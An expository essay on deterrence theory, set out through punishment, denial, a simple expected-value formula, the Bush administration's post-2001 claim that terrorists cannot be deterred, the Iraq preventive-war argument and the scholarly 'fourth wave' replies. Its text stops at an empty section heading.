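# Can Terrorists Be Deterred? How Deterrence Theory Changed After 2001, and Whether It Applies to Loosely Organized AI Developers

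## What does it take to deter someone?

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by making them expect that acting will leave them worse off than refraining. Police forces and parents rely on it as much as armies do, but most of the theory comes from the study of nuclear war. In *Some Thoughts on Deterrence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Vick (1983) found the idea in Thucydides' history of the Peloponnesian War. In that history, an envoy from Corcyra tells the Athenians that an alliance would make their enemies think twice. By Vick's account, the idea then received little attention outside the law until the atomic bomb appeared in 1945. The strategist Bernard Brodie argued that armed forces, whose chief purpose had been to win wars, must now avert them. By the late 1950s, American scholars and officials had worked out a theory of how the threat of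 retaliation might do so.

Early deterrence theorists had in mind two states, each with a government and cities to lose. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US officials doubted that the theory could apply to terrorists, and scholars spent the next two decades arguing over which parts of it could. A similar question now arises about AI developers who have no single owner, headquarters or home state. The answer in both cases depends on what deterrence needs in order to work.

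### Deterrence, force, defence and persuasion

The economist Thomas Schelling supplied much of the vocabulary of deterrence. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he separated brute force, which overcomes an enemy's strength, from coercion, which influences the enemy's choices. Jail can serve either purpose. If the authorities lock criminals up to prevent them from committing more crimes, success is measured by how many they hold, but if they use prison as a threat, it is measured by how few they need to lock up. Killing or capturing a bomber on the way to the target is brute force because it stops the attack without changing the bomber's mind. The same killing may also coerce other people, if hearing of it deters them.

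Defence also differs from deterrence, although the two overlap in practice. Defence limits the damage if an attack comes, while deterrence influences the decision to attack. Snyder (1961), in *Deterrence and Defense*, set out to bring the two into one framework, since governments have to choose how much of each to buy. A wall can provide both. It can defend even if the attacker doesn't know about it, but it deters him only if he knows about it and stays away as a result.

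Deterrence also differs from persuasion. In *Deterring Terrorism* (2006), the political scientists Trager and Zagorcheva define a deterrence strategy by two elements: a threat or action meant to raise the costs an adversary expects from some behaviour, and an explicit or implicit offer of a different outcome if the adversary refrains. They add that the deterrer must impose the costs itself, at least in some circumstances. This excludes foreign aid and campaigns to win "hearts and minds", though these may also prevent attacks. Other writers define deterrence more broadly.

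### Punishment, denial and compellence

Snyder divided deterrence into two kinds. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to respond to an act by harming something the other side values, such as warning a terrorist group that an attack will bring air strikes on the group's bases. Deterrence by denial means discouraging an act by making it look likely to fail or achieve little, for example by reinforcing cockpit doors.

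Denial includes political measures as well as physical defenses. Trager and Zagorcheva include a government's efforts to convince terrorists that it will make no concessions, because a bombing that changes no policy fails by the bombers' own standard, even if it goes off as planned. *Beyond deterrence* (2023), an article on denial strategies, makes the related point that the power to deny an opponent its objectives matters before a war as well as during one, because it affects the opponent's decision about whether to attack.

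Compellence is the use of threats or force to make someone stop or reverse what they are already doing. Schelling coined the word, and in *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of the same book, he explained how compellence differs from deterrence. A deterrer can lay a minefield and wait, because the first move is up to the opponent. A government that wants to compel has to act first and keep up the pressure until the other side gives way. It also has to set a deadline and explain how much compliance is enough. "Stop where you are" is a clear demand, but "go back" leaves open how far. In June 1945 French troops occupied a province in northern Italy against Allied plans and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. This worked, partly because the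 pressure grew slowly and gave the French no single act to fight over. Schelling noted that telling an opponent to stop something already under way is much like compellence, even when governments call it deterrence. This matters for armed groups because they are often in the middle of a campaign when a state sets out to deter them.

Michael Mazarr, in a chapter of *Deterrence in the 21st Century* (edited by Osinga and Sweijs, 2021), distinguishes general deterrence, the steady effort to discourage attack over years of relative quiet, from immediate deterrence, the attempt to stop a particular attack that seems close. Most of the classic studies found immediate deterrence harder. By the time of a crisis, the would-be attacker may be so committed that backing down looks worse than going ahead.

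### The conditions for success

For either punishment or denial to deter, the other side must understand the threat and give enough weight to what it stands to gain or lose. It doesn't have to be perfectly rational. Trager and Zagorcheva cite the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1979 that the theory's main claims hold even when people are much less than fully rational. But Schelling wrote that a threat cannot work on someone who cannot hear it, understand it or control himself.

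Governments often fail to meet the first of these conditions because they are vague. Mazarr gives the examples of Korea in 1950 and Iraq in 1990, when the United States did not make clear what it would do about an invasion. In both cases, a strongly motivated aggressor could believe that it would be able to seize what it wanted before anyone responded decisively.

Punishment also requires that the deterrer be able to put at risk something the other side values more than whatever it expects to gain by acting. The threat must be credible too, and its credibility depends on how far the other side believes that the deterrer will keep its word. The other side has reason for doubt when carrying out the threat would hurt the deterrer more than letting the matter drop. Trager and Zagorcheva accept that retaliation may involve a short-term sacrifice, as long as the deterrer comes out ahead in the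 long run. Schelling observed that nobody in the 1960s needed convincing that American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. One remedy he described is to remove one's own way out, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. The enemy must then decide what to do about an opponent who can only fight.

Amir Lupovici, in *Israeli Deterrence and the October 7 Attack* (2024), a paper for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, reports that researchers broadly agree on a shorter list of requirements for deterrence by punishment: capability, credibility and communication. The list is useful, but it leaves the deterrer's promise implicit.

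### Why a threat is also an offer

To be deterred, a target has to believe two things, that the deterrer will strike if the target acts and that the deterrer will hold back if it does not. As Schelling put it, "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the other person also hears "And if you stop I won't". Someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. Efforts to strengthen the first belief can weaken the second. Trager and Zagorcheva give the example of a nuclear state that adds to its arsenal. More weapons cannot weaken its threat, but they may give it more reason to strike first. That would make its promise of restraint harder to believe and give its rival more reason to strike first. Vick similarly argued that states that look like "wimps" invite attack because they seem easy targets, and that "bullies" invite it because they frighten others into pre-empting them.

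Deterrence is therefore a kind of bargain, and a bargain needs an outcome that both sides prefer to a fight in which each does its worst. No such outcome exists when their preferences are exactly opposed, because the deterrer likes anything the target would accept in place of the fight less than the fight itself. The deterrer would not want to keep any offer that the target would accept. Schelling imagined two enemies who each delight most in the other's pain, and concluded that they would go on hurting each other.

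This condition is narrower than it may sound, because it concerns only how the two sides rank the possible outcomes. Even bitter enemies can agree on which outcomes are worst, and a shared interest in avoiding mutual damage gives them enough to bargain over. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about nearly everything, but both preferred the Cold War to a nuclear exchange.

### The calculation in symbols

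Trager and Zagorcheva state the basic rule in words. A person preparing an attack will give up when the risks of detection and punishment outweigh the benefits of success multiplied by the chance of success. With a term added for the value of holding back, deterrence succeeds when

pB − qC < R

Here p is the chance that the act succeeds, B is the value of success to the actor, q is the chance of punishment, and C is the harm the punishment would do to the actor. R is the value of refraining, which includes anything the deterrer offers and the time, money and risk the actor avoids by not trying. All five are the actor's own estimates, and B, C and R reflect the actor's own values.

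Suppose a group gives itself an even chance of success (p = 0.5) in an attack worth 100 to it, and expects a one-in-five chance (q = 0.2) of a punishment it values at −150. Refraining brings neither gain nor loss, so R = 0. The attack is worth 50 − 30 = 20, which is more than 0, so the group attacks. The table shows the effect of changing one value at a time, and then of making the prize ten times as large.

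| Situation | p | B | q | C | pB − qC | Decision if R = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 100 | 0.2 | 150 | 20 | Attack |
| Half the chance of success | 0.25 | 100 | 0.2 | 150 | −5 | Refrain |
| Twice the chance of punishment | 0.5 | 100 | 0.4 | 150 | −10 | Refrain |
| Ten times the prize | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 150 | 470 | Attack |
| Ten times the prize, certain punishment | 0.5 | 1,000 | 1 | 150 | 350 | Attack |

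Denial mainly affects p, but it also lowers B when it removes the political reward from a successful attack. Punishment affects q and C. An offer raises R. With the starting values, any arrangement that made restraint worth more than 20 would deter as well as a better lock or a harsher penalty.

With B at 1,000, the same punishment has little effect. It reduces the expected gain of 500 by 30, and even certain punishment would reduce it by only 150. If the other terms stayed the same, deterring this actor would require either raising R above 470 or using denial to cut the chance of success below 3 percent. The actor is still making the same kind of rational calculation as before, but it places a very high value on the prize.

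The promise not to punish a group that refrains also matters. In the second row, the group refrains because attacking is worth −5. Suppose it comes to expect the same one-in-five chance of the same punishment even if it refrains. R is then −30, so the group attacks, because −5 is less bad. A harsher penalty would not help, because it would lower the value of attacking and the value of refraining by the same amount.

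Vick worked a similar example for a state considering a nuclear strike. The state expects an 80 percent chance of losing 10 to retaliation and a 20 percent chance of gaining 10 unpunished, for an expected value of −6, compared with 0 for doing nothing. In his version, the attacker either suffers retaliation or wins. Using separate values for p and q also allows for attackers who succeed and are then caught, or who fail and get away, both of which are fairly common in terrorism.

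### What the calculation leaves out

Vick warned that any numbers an analyst puts into the formula are arbitrary, and that there is little evidence that leaders reason this way. He also argued that people treat a probability below some threshold as zero. By the formula's logic, a traveller who gives his own death a value of minus infinity should never fly from Los Angeles to New York, yet people do. The formula gives a 1 percent chance of losing 3,000 the same weight as a 20 percent chance of losing 150, since both come to 30, but in practice people may ignore the first. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024), a review of studies of how the risk of sanctions affects lawbreaking, similarly concluded that the perceived certainty of punishment matters more than any other factor. That finding may not fully apply to armed movements, but it is a reason to doubt that a state can make up for a low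 q by announcing a very large C.

Misperception is a larger problem. Because the five values are beliefs, a deterrer with overwhelming strength can still fail, and Mazarr calls perceptions the dominant variable in deterrence. Japan's leaders went to war in 1941 believing that they faced national ruin if they did not, so they set R extremely low. They also convinced themselves that they could win. Mazarr suggests that such wishful thinking often supports a decision that leaders have already made. If so, their estimate of p is a result of the decision, and correcting the estimate may not change their minds.

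Anger is also hard to fit into the formula. The satisfaction of revenge could count as part of B, but the formula treats its terms as independent, and a reprisal meant to raise C for the next attack may also raise B by giving more people something to avenge. Trager and Zagorcheva concede that retaliation that kills bystanders can inflame hatred of the retaliating state and rally support for the terrorists. Theorists have usually discussed denial as a matter of calculation, and *Beyond deterrence* calls for rethinking its emotional effects too.

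Finally, the formula describes a single actor, but a group contains many. Schelling recalled the early air raids on London in 1940. For the people being bombed, the raids were pure pain, and Churchill worried that Londoners might panic. For his government, which was not going to change policy over a few casualties, the raids were a cause of inefficiency, because they made people late for work or afraid to go. C was therefore very different for the public and for the people making the decisions. It may differ as widely among a leader, a financier and a recruit in an armed group, so each needs a separate calculation. Even then, deterring one of them may change little. Trager and Zagorcheva observe that deterring an individual weakens the group only where the group has trouble replacing that person.

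## Why did US officials say terrorists could not be deterred?

President George W. Bush made the claim on June 1, 2002, in a speech to graduating cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. He said that American defence had long relied on deterrence and on containment, the Cold War policy of keeping a hostile state from expanding without going to war with it. "In some cases, those strategies still apply," he said. But deterrence, which he described as "the promise of massive retaliation against nations", meant nothing against "shadowy terrorist networks with no nation or citizens to defend" (*Commencement Address at the United States Military Academy*, official text in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2002).

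In September the administration repeated the claim in its National Security Strategy, the document in which a president explains security policy to Congress. The best-known sentence is in the chapter on weapons of mass destruction, *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*. It says that "traditional concepts of deterrence will not work against a terrorist enemy" because this enemy aims at wanton destruction and the killing of innocents, its soldiers seek martyrdom, and its "most potent protection is statelessness".

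### How much the claim covered

Both statements are narrower than the claim that nothing can deter terrorists. Retaliation against nations is only one form of deterrence by punishment, and a group without a nation falls outside it almost by definition. The word "traditional" also left room for newer concepts. The administration wrote only that deterrence based on retaliation alone was "less likely to work" against rogue states, its term for hostile governments that sought weapons of mass destruction and sponsored terrorism. It even kept a form of deterrence by denial, arguing that limiting the harm such weapons could do to Americans would help deter the people who had them by persuading them that they could not get what they wanted. The White House also promised homeland security measures to "protect against and deter attack" in the strategy's chapter on terrorism, *Strengthen Alliances to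 Defeat Global Terrorism and Work to Prevent Attacks*.

Official summaries soon left these qualifications out. *Bush Sends New National Security Strategy to Congress* (2002), a government article introducing the strategy, said that it "essentially abandons concepts of deterrence". Vice President Dick Cheney, in remarks published by the White House (2003), said that deterrence "will no longer do" against an enemy with no country to defend and no assets to destroy. According to a Wilson Center study of the new policy, Secretary of State Colin Powell instead tried to calm critics, many of them in Europe, by stressing the policy's continuity with the past and insisting that deterrence was not dead. Until the government reversed its position in 2006, critics set out to answer the unqualified claim that terrorists could not be deterred.

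### The arguments behind it

Trager and Zagorcheva sort the objections to deterring terrorists into problems of irrationality, motivation and the lack of a "return address".

Some people argued that terrorists cannot be deterred because they do not weigh costs and benefits, so changing their chance of success or the severity of punishment will not affect them. Trager and Zagorcheva found this argument mostly in the popular press. In *Deterrence and the Contemporary Situation in the Middle East*, the political scientist Patrick Morgan wrote that its usual form holds that terrorists are so irrationally dedicated to their cause that no threat of retaliation can move them, and cites suicide attacks as evidence. Morgan thought that deterrence could work on some terrorists. Bush came close to the argument at West Point when he spoke of "a few mad terrorists and tyrants", but the strategy's chapters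 on terrorism and weapons do not mention irrationality.

The strategy's reference to martyrdom is part of a different argument, that terrorists value their cause more than their lives. Someone may calculate carefully and still be indifferent to punishment. The journalist Fareed Zakaria, in a passage that National Review (2003) reprinted to dispute it, asked, "How do you deter someone who is willing, indeed eager, to die?" Trager and Zagorcheva state the problem by quoting a 2005 book by the political scientist Robert Pape, who described attackers as "not deterred by fear of punishment or of anything else". But Pape had written in an earlier article, *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* (2003), that even if many suicide attackers are irrational or fanatical, the leaders who recruit and direct them are not.

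If this argument is right, B, the value of success in the earlier calculation, is much larger than C, the harm from punishment, as it was for the actor who attacked even when punishment was certain. Denial also seems to fail against highly motivated groups, because a sufficiently committed group will attack even with a small chance of success.

The "return address" argument concerns q, the chance of punishment. The political scientist Richard Betts wrote in *The Soft Underbelly of American Primacy* (2002) that terrorists "lack a return address against which retaliation can be visited", a phrase Trager and Zagorcheva quote. Even a threat of terrible punishment has little force if the government cannot find the people it means to punish. Bush told the cadets that the United States had to uncover terrorist cells in 60 or more countries. Statelessness in the strategy refers to this difficulty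 of finding terrorists. The argument applies only to punishment, however, since a reinforced cockpit door stops a hijacker whether or not anyone knows where he came from.

Al-Qaeda was hard to deter partly because the United States intended to destroy it, and not only because of its own beliefs. Davis and Jenkins (2002), in *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, a RAND study for the Defense Department's research agency, pointed out that deterrence normally involves an exchange, such as leaving a group alone in return for its restraint. But the United States was trying to eradicate terrorist organizations, and they knew it. The White House had ruled out concessions and deals and had promised to "disrupt and destroy" terrorist groups of global reach. After September 11, hardly anyone in Washington would have offered al-Qaeda such an exchange. Davis and Jenkins thought that crushing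 al-Qaeda might still deter other groups later.

Davis and Jenkins argued in this study that deterrence was too narrow an idea to organize a whole strategy around. They recommended a wider set of influences, both coercive and positive, that still included deterrence, and they stated flatly that "terrorists are not irrational". Writers often quote the study as a dismissal of deterrence because it called the concept "both too limiting and too naive" for the war on terrorism.

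### From deterrence to striking first

A government that cannot deter an attack can try to block it or destroy the attacker first. Bush argued at West Point that blocking was not enough. The September 11 attacks had needed a few dozen men and a few hundred thousand dollars, less than the price of a tank. With chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, a group of that size might do catastrophic harm. Bush concluded that Americans had to be ready for "preemptive action", because if they waited for threats to materialize fully, they would have "waited too long".

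Preemption normally means striking an enemy who is about to attack. Henry Kissinger, in *The Rules on Preventive Force*, gave two conditions: the adversary can do great and perhaps irreversible damage, and it has shown that it intends to do so imminently. He noted that governments more or less accept a right to use force in such cases. Preventive war targets a danger that may arise later. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq had no nuclear weapon and no attack was near, so the raid was preventive, and the UN Security Council condemned it. The strategist Colin Gray accepted that preventive war has a place in US strategy, but according to the foreword to his monograph on the subject, officials and analysts had confused it with preemption, which is not controversial.

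In its 2002 strategy, the White House started from the accepted rule that a state may act against an imminent danger, and noted that legal scholars usually looked for visible signs, such as armies and navies preparing to attack. It argued that terrorists and rogue states would give no such signs because they could hide their weapons and use them without warning. "We must adapt the concept of imminent threat", it concluded, and it reserved the right to act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". It also said that the United States would not use force against every emerging threat and that no nation should use preemption as a pretext for aggression.

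The premise about hidden weapons was reasonable, but the conclusion removed most of the distinction between preemption and prevention. If nobody knows when an attack will come, it may be a week or ten years away, or it may never come. Kissinger similarly wrote that the American doctrine was not really about preemption as commonly defined. He thought that terrorist groups operating from other states' territory were the most obvious targets for genuine preemption.

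Doubts about deterrence made it easier to argue for preventive war. A government that believes it can deter an enemy can wait, as the United States did for decades with the Soviet Union, but if it loses that belief, waiting looks dangerous. As the Washington Examiner's *Deterrence and Prevention* (2003) describes the debate over Iraq, war was unnecessary if threats could keep the country's ruler, Saddam Hussein, from using weapons of mass destruction, but preventive action was necessary if nobody could be confident that they would.

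### How Iraq entered the argument

The "return address" problem also counts against striking first because, as Trager and Zagorcheva observe, force is useless against terrorists whom nobody can find. States are easy to find, and the administration linked them to terrorists on the grounds that a hostile state might arm terrorists.

At West Point, Bush said that "unbalanced dictators" could fire weapons of mass destruction on missiles or "secretly provide them to terrorist allies". In its strategy, the White House wrote that deterrence would not work on terrorists, and directly afterward that the overlap between states that sponsored terrorism and states that sought such weapons "compels us to action". Kozaryn (2002), in *Cheney Says Grave Threats Require Pre-emptive Action*, reported that Cheney warned in August 2002 of such weapons being held by terrorists, by a "murderous dictator", or by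 both in partnership. Cheney judged the risks of inaction to be far greater than the risk of action.

US officials reasoned roughly that Iraq could expect devastating retaliation if it attacked the United States openly, but might hope to escape blame if it secretly gave a weapon to terrorists. In their view, the terrorists would use the weapon because they had no state to lose and no fear of death, and American intelligence would have no mobilization to detect. The officials concluded that the safest course was to remove the Iraqi government before it could hand anything over. An argument for preempting terrorists thus became an argument for preventive war against a state.

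For this danger to become real, Iraq would have to possess a suitable weapon, Saddam would have to decide to give it to terrorists and believe that the United States could not trace it or would not act on its suspicions, and the terrorists would have to carry out the attack. Each step was possible, but all of them together were less likely than any one alone. Jeffrey Record (2003), a former Senate Armed Services Committee staff member, complained that the administration came close to inferring Iraq's intentions from its capabilities. He quoted Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage on "the inevitability" that such weapons "will be used against us or our interests".

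### The best case for the officials' view

US officials had good reason to doubt that al-Qaeda could be deterred. In *Dealing with Terrorism* (2001), Philip Heymann, a Harvard law professor and former US deputy attorney general, considered why foreign terrorists had so rarely struck inside the United States. They might have thought such attacks too difficult or risky, feared American retaliation against the states that sheltered them, or avoided mass killing because it could lose them sympathy. After September 11, none of these concerns seemed likely to prevent attacks reliably.

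Heymann also doubted that the threat of arrest would discourage recruits, especially suicidal ones. The penalties were already severe, so the government could strengthen the threat only by making capture more likely, a change the most motivated fringe of a movement might hardly notice. He could imagine punishing terrorism by helping the causes its supporters hated. This might sway rational leaders, but it would also give their followers new evidence of American hostility.

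Davis and Jenkins found other obstacles to deterrence inside the groups. Terrorism gave members status and power, and a leader who urged restraint risked being accused of betrayal or even killed. Al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, declared in 1998 that every Muslim who was able had a duty to kill Americans, including civilians. He had also concluded from the Soviet defeat in Afghanistan that a superpower could lose.

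The possible scale of an attack strengthened the case against relying on deterrence. Deterrence that works on most groups most of the time may be good enough against car bombs, but a single failure involving a nuclear weapon would be a disaster. Officials therefore only had to show that deterrence was too unreliable to depend on alone, not that it always fails against terrorists. The White House came close to this argument in its more careful passages, writing for example that the United States could "no longer solely rely on a reactive posture". This is a strong argument for better defences and for pursuing al-Qaeda, but a weaker one for attacking Iraq, because most of the evidence about recruits, martyrdom and hidden cells is irrelevant to how a head of state behaves.

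Saddam's view of the 1991 Gulf War was a separate reason to doubt that threats would restrain him. The Wisconsin Project, a research group that works against the spread of nuclear weapons, noted in *Iraq* that he believed his chemical weapons had deterred the Americans from marching on Baghdad. A leader who believed that might take more risks with a larger arsenal. But the same account describes an understanding that the United States would let him survive if he did not use poison gas. By that account, he had responded to a threat combined with an offer, as deterrence theory would predict.

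### Deterring sponsors but not Saddam

Critics noticed that the administration was still trying to deter states from helping terrorists. Bush had warned at West Point that all nations choosing aggression and terror "will pay a price", which is a deterrent threat. The White House wrote that it made no distinction between terrorists and those who knowingly harboured them. Trager and Zagorcheva point out that the administration's 2003 strategy for combating terrorism discussed deterring state sponsors at length but did not otherwise mention deterrence explicitly. If threats could stop other governments from supporting terrorists, it was hard to see why they could not stop Iraq from arming them.

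According to the Foreign Service Journal (2005), Condoleezza Rice, later Bush's national security adviser, had taken the critics' side in January 2000, when she wrote that rogue states could never use weapons of mass destruction because doing so would "bring national obliteration". Prospect's *An unnecessary war* (2003) argued from Saddam's record that he was "eminently deterrable".

The administration's position was not strictly contradictory. A ruler deterred from sheltering a group, which is hard to hide, might still risk a secret transfer that could leave no proof. But this defense depends on how likely Saddam thought he was to get away with it, and the claim that terrorists could not be deterred offered no evidence on that. The strategy said deterrence would fail against terrorists because they sought martyrdom and were stateless, but Saddam governed a state and had shown every sign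 of wanting to stay alive.

Deterrence also depends on a promise not to attack an adversary who holds back, and threatening to overthrow Saddam weakened that promise. A writer in The American Conservative argued that if Saddam was reckless enough to invite his own destruction unprovoked, he would certainly use everything he had once the United States set out to remove him and he had "nothing left to lose". Betts's phrase about the return address had become a standard argument that terrorists could not be deterred, but he did not apply it to Iraq. He later wrote that the United States had rejected deterrence where it should have embraced it, and that one result was an "unnecessary and disastrous war".

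## How did scholars answer the claim?

President Bush was still making the claim in 2006, when he told another class at West Point that terrorists "cannot be deterred – but they will be defeated". Wilner (2008), in *Global Counterterrorism*, quoted the speech and traced the claim to a view of terrorist groups as irrational, suicidal organizations with no hierarchy or territory. Like most scholars who took up the question after 2001, he thought this view was wrong. These scholars argued that deterrence could keep some people in a terrorist movement from doing some of the things the movement needed, though few expected a threat to stop a committed bomber on the way to a target.

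### Four waves of research

Robert Jervis's *Deterrence Theory Revisited* (1979) described the deterrence research of its time as a third wave, and later writers have continued the numbering. The first wave came with the atomic bomb, when Brodie and a few others asked what the new weapon meant for strategy. In the second, from the 1950s, Schelling, Snyder and their colleagues used game theory and imagined scenarios to work out the main concepts. Researchers in the third wave, during the 1970s, tested those concepts against historical cases and paid more attention to psychology. Jervis, a political scientist, credited this work with showing how deterrence fails in practice. He also complained that the theory had no clear limits, did not explain how to change an opponent's motives, and ignored rewards, and all three gaps mattered once the opponent was al-Qaeda.

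According to a later chapter by Wilner, interest in deterrence research faded in the 1990s because the Cold War, which had driven it, was over. The attacks of September 11 revived it. In *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition*, Sin (2024) dates the fourth wave of this research from about the mid-2000s to the mid-2010s and describes it as an attempt to apply deterrence theory to newer threats such as terrorism, rogue states and ethnic conflict. Some of its ideas were older. In 1998, Robert Harkavy had proposed deterring an opponent through a third party, and in February 2001, Michael Powers had argued that terrorism should be treated as a long process with many points at which to intervene.

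The first replies to the claim appeared in 2002. The National Research Council's *Discouraging Terrorism* examined what terrorists value, since a threat has to put something of value at risk. The head of the Defense Department's research agency had asked RAND to do much the same, hoping to find a concept as useful as nuclear deterrence had been. Davis and Jenkins told him that the Cold War theory was a poor model. In 2004 Doron Almog, a retired Israeli general, published an article on cumulative deterrence, the idea that repeated blows and failures gradually teach an enemy to give up violence. Trager and Zagorcheva's article, published in the winter of 2005/06, stated outright that the claim was wrong. James Lebovic's book on deterring terrorists and rogue states followed in 2007.

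By 2010 there was enough research for Jeffrey Knopf and Amir Lupovici to publish surveys of it. Wilner's article *Deterring the Undeterrable* (2011) added deterrence by delegitimization to punishment and denial. He and Andreas Wenger then edited *Deterring Terrorism* (2012), a collection based on a 2009 conference, and he expanded his own argument in *Deterring Rational Fanatics* (2015). Osinga and Sweijs have since suggested that a fifth wave of deterrence research has begun, partly about new technology.

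### Are terrorists irrational?

Some scholars also called terrorists irrational, and Wilner collected several examples. Mark Juergensmeyer, who studies religious violence, wrote that the new terrorism appeared "pointless since it does not lead directly to any strategic goal". Barry Cooper, a Canadian political scientist, thought modern terrorists lived in "a second reality of their own construction".

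Trager and Zagorcheva answered with research on how terrorist groups behave. These groups usually rank their goals by importance and choose the strategies that best advance them. Weak movements turn to terrorism because they have no better means. Pape had found that groups used suicide bombing in campaigns to coerce democracies, and adopted it because it had worked. Trager and Zagorcheva added that groups often put interest ahead of ideology, citing al-Qaeda's decision before the 2003 war to cooperate with Iraq's secular Baathists. This example is weak because the 9/11 Commission had found no evidence of a working partnership between al-Qaeda and Saddam's government.

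Attacks that look senseless may also have a purpose. Kydd and Walter, in *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), list five strategies, each aimed at changing what some audience believes. Groups that use attrition try to convince a government that it will suffer heavy losses if it keeps a policy. Those that use intimidation try to convince the population that the government cannot protect it. Spoilers attack to destroy trust between a government and moderates on the terrorists' own side. In outbidding, groups compete with rivals for support. In provocation, they try to draw the government into indiscriminate violence that will drive people towards the terrorists.

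Deterrence can work on imperfect reasoners, as Jervis had pointed out. They only have to act differently when the prospects get worse, and a group that picks among strategies meets that standard. But this only answers the objection that terrorists cannot weigh costs. A group that wants to provoke retaliation weighs them carefully and counts retaliation as a gain. In the earlier formula, its C is negative, so a more certain punishment makes attacking more attractive. Threatening such a group with air strikes would be a mistake even though it is rational. Wilner raised the possibility that al-Qaeda wanted more Western military intervention because of the upheaval it would cause.

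The reply is also about groups, and Trager and Zagorcheva say it may not hold for every individual. An organization has to recruit, train, arm and pay people, and leaders who ignore consequences for long are likely to lose their followers or their lives. Someone acting alone faces no such pressure and may have confused or private motives. A lone attacker also has no financiers or commanders whom a government could threaten instead, and the government may not learn of the attacker in time to send any message. General measures such as a visible guard or a high chance of arrest may still discourage some of these people, but the evidence that organizations behave strategically gives little reason to expect it.

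Apocalyptic groups are harder to deter. In 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway. According to *Deterring violent non-state actors* (Elbahy, 2019), the sect hoped that the resulting disorder would bring down the political and social system. The hope was far-fetched, but the sect was still choosing a means to an end. Its goal made it hard to deter, because a group that wants society to collapse has little reason to accept any bargain a government could offer. Trager and Zagorcheva allow a partial exception, "temporary deterrence", in which a group holds back while it prepares for a larger attack. The delay gives the state more time to find the group, but it also gives the group more time to prepare.

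Davis and Jenkins made a similar distinction within al-Qaeda. Some terrorists have practical political aims and will stop once they achieve them. Others live for the action or the religious commitment and change their objectives so that they can continue. Davis and Jenkins put bin Laden in the second group and thought governments usually had to eradicate, deflect or isolate such people, but they thought many people in the wider al-Qaeda network belonged to the first.

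### A wider theory and a lower standard

Cold War theorists usually wrote as though a threat had one recipient. Davis and Jenkins called it a mistake to treat al-Qaeda that way, because it was a system of people with different roles and different things to lose, and it had no single centre whose destruction would bring down the rest. Davis and Jenkins therefore advised the United States to put pressure on many parts of the system at once, without knowing in advance where the pressure would work. Later scholars also divided terrorism into separate activities. Sin lists recruitment, financing, training, weapons acquisition, planning and the attack itself, each involving decisions a government might influence.

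The United States could hardly promise restraint to an organization it meant to destroy, but treating the enemy as a system also gave scholars an answer to this problem. In *Fencing in Warfare* (2013), Wilner argued that a state can threaten others involved in terrorism while it fights the group's core. It can also try to deter one kind of conduct during a war, as both sides did with chemical weapons in the Second World War, but this works only if the state still has a harsher response in reserve.

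Scholars also looked beyond military retaliation. A state may have territory, industry and an army to lose, but a terrorist group may care more about its popularity, religious standing, unity or safe haven, and bombing is often a poor way to threaten these. Davis and Jenkins set out a ladder of ten kinds of influence, which runs from co-opting opponents, offering them inducements and persuading them, through threats and denial, to crushing one enemy to deter the next. Other writers focused on putting pressure on host states, making attacks fail or turning a group's supporters against its methods.

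The scholars' answer partly conceded the Bush administration's point, since the White House had dismissed only "traditional" deterrence and much of the fourth wave was untraditional. Trager and Zagorcheva's definition of deterrence excludes the persuasion and inducements at the bottom of the ladder, and critics later complained that the word "deterrence" had come to cover too much. The scholars had a good case that terrorists can be influenced, but a more limited one that the threat of retaliation can deter them.

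They also changed what counted as success. Between nuclear powers, deterrence had to work every time. If a new security measure leads a group to abandon five of the 20 bombings it would otherwise have attempted, deterrence has failed 15 times, but the measure may have saved many lives. Police judge their work against crime this way. The standard also had some precedent in military affairs. Trager and Zagorcheva quote a review by the political scientist Edward Rhodes, who concluded from studies of non-nuclear deterrence between states that "it will regularly fail". The lower standard is reasonable for car bombs and hijackings, but it does not address the administration's fear of a single nuclear attack.

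### What the surveys found

Knopf, then at the US Naval Postgraduate School, reviewed the new research several times, and his main survey appeared in *Contemporary Security Policy* in April 2010. In *The Fourth Wave in Deterrence Theory* (2008), Knopf judged the research favourably overall but wanted more attention to the trade-offs in applying its advice. In *Terrorism and the Fourth Wave in Deterrence Research* (2010), a companion paper to the main survey, Knopf reported a "surprising consensus" that deterrence was still potentially relevant, though nobody expected it to work every time. Indirect deterrence, denial and delegitimization had received the most attention.

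The consensus is weaker evidence than it first appears, because scholars who think deterrence is useless against terrorists have little reason to spend years working out how to improve it. Those who wrote about the subject were therefore likely to be sympathetic to the idea. The economist Bruno Frey, who recommended positive incentives instead, was one of the few exceptions. Knopf also found that the ideas needed far more empirical testing, so most of the agreement in 2010 was about what could work in principle.

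Lupovici's survey of the same year, *The Emerging Fourth Wave of Deterrence Theory*, gave more weight to constructivism, which studies how shared ideas and identities shape political behaviour. Constructivists hold that a threat's effect depends partly on what it means to the people who receive it, so theorists cannot assume what those people count as a loss.

The sharpest dispute Knopf found was over whether to threaten the societies that terrorists claim to represent. Supporters reasoned that people who do not fear for themselves may fear for their community. Fisher argued in *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values* (2007) that advocates of deterrence had not acknowledged how brutal an effective policy would have to be, and that the real obstacle was American humanity and idealism. But brutality might also have failed, because threatening Muslim populations would have supported al-Qaeda's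 story that the United States was their enemy. Most of the people threatened would also have had no control over the attackers, so their own restraint would not have kept them safe.

Milder methods also involve trade-offs. Trager and Zagorcheva warned that using force against many groups at once gives them a common enemy and a reason to help one another, which a state trying to isolate al-Qaeda should want to avoid. By 2013 Knopf sounded more cautious. In *Use With Caution*, published in World Politics Review, he called the revival of deterrence "a mixed blessing" and deterrence itself "both necessary and dangerous".

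### Marginalists and sceptics

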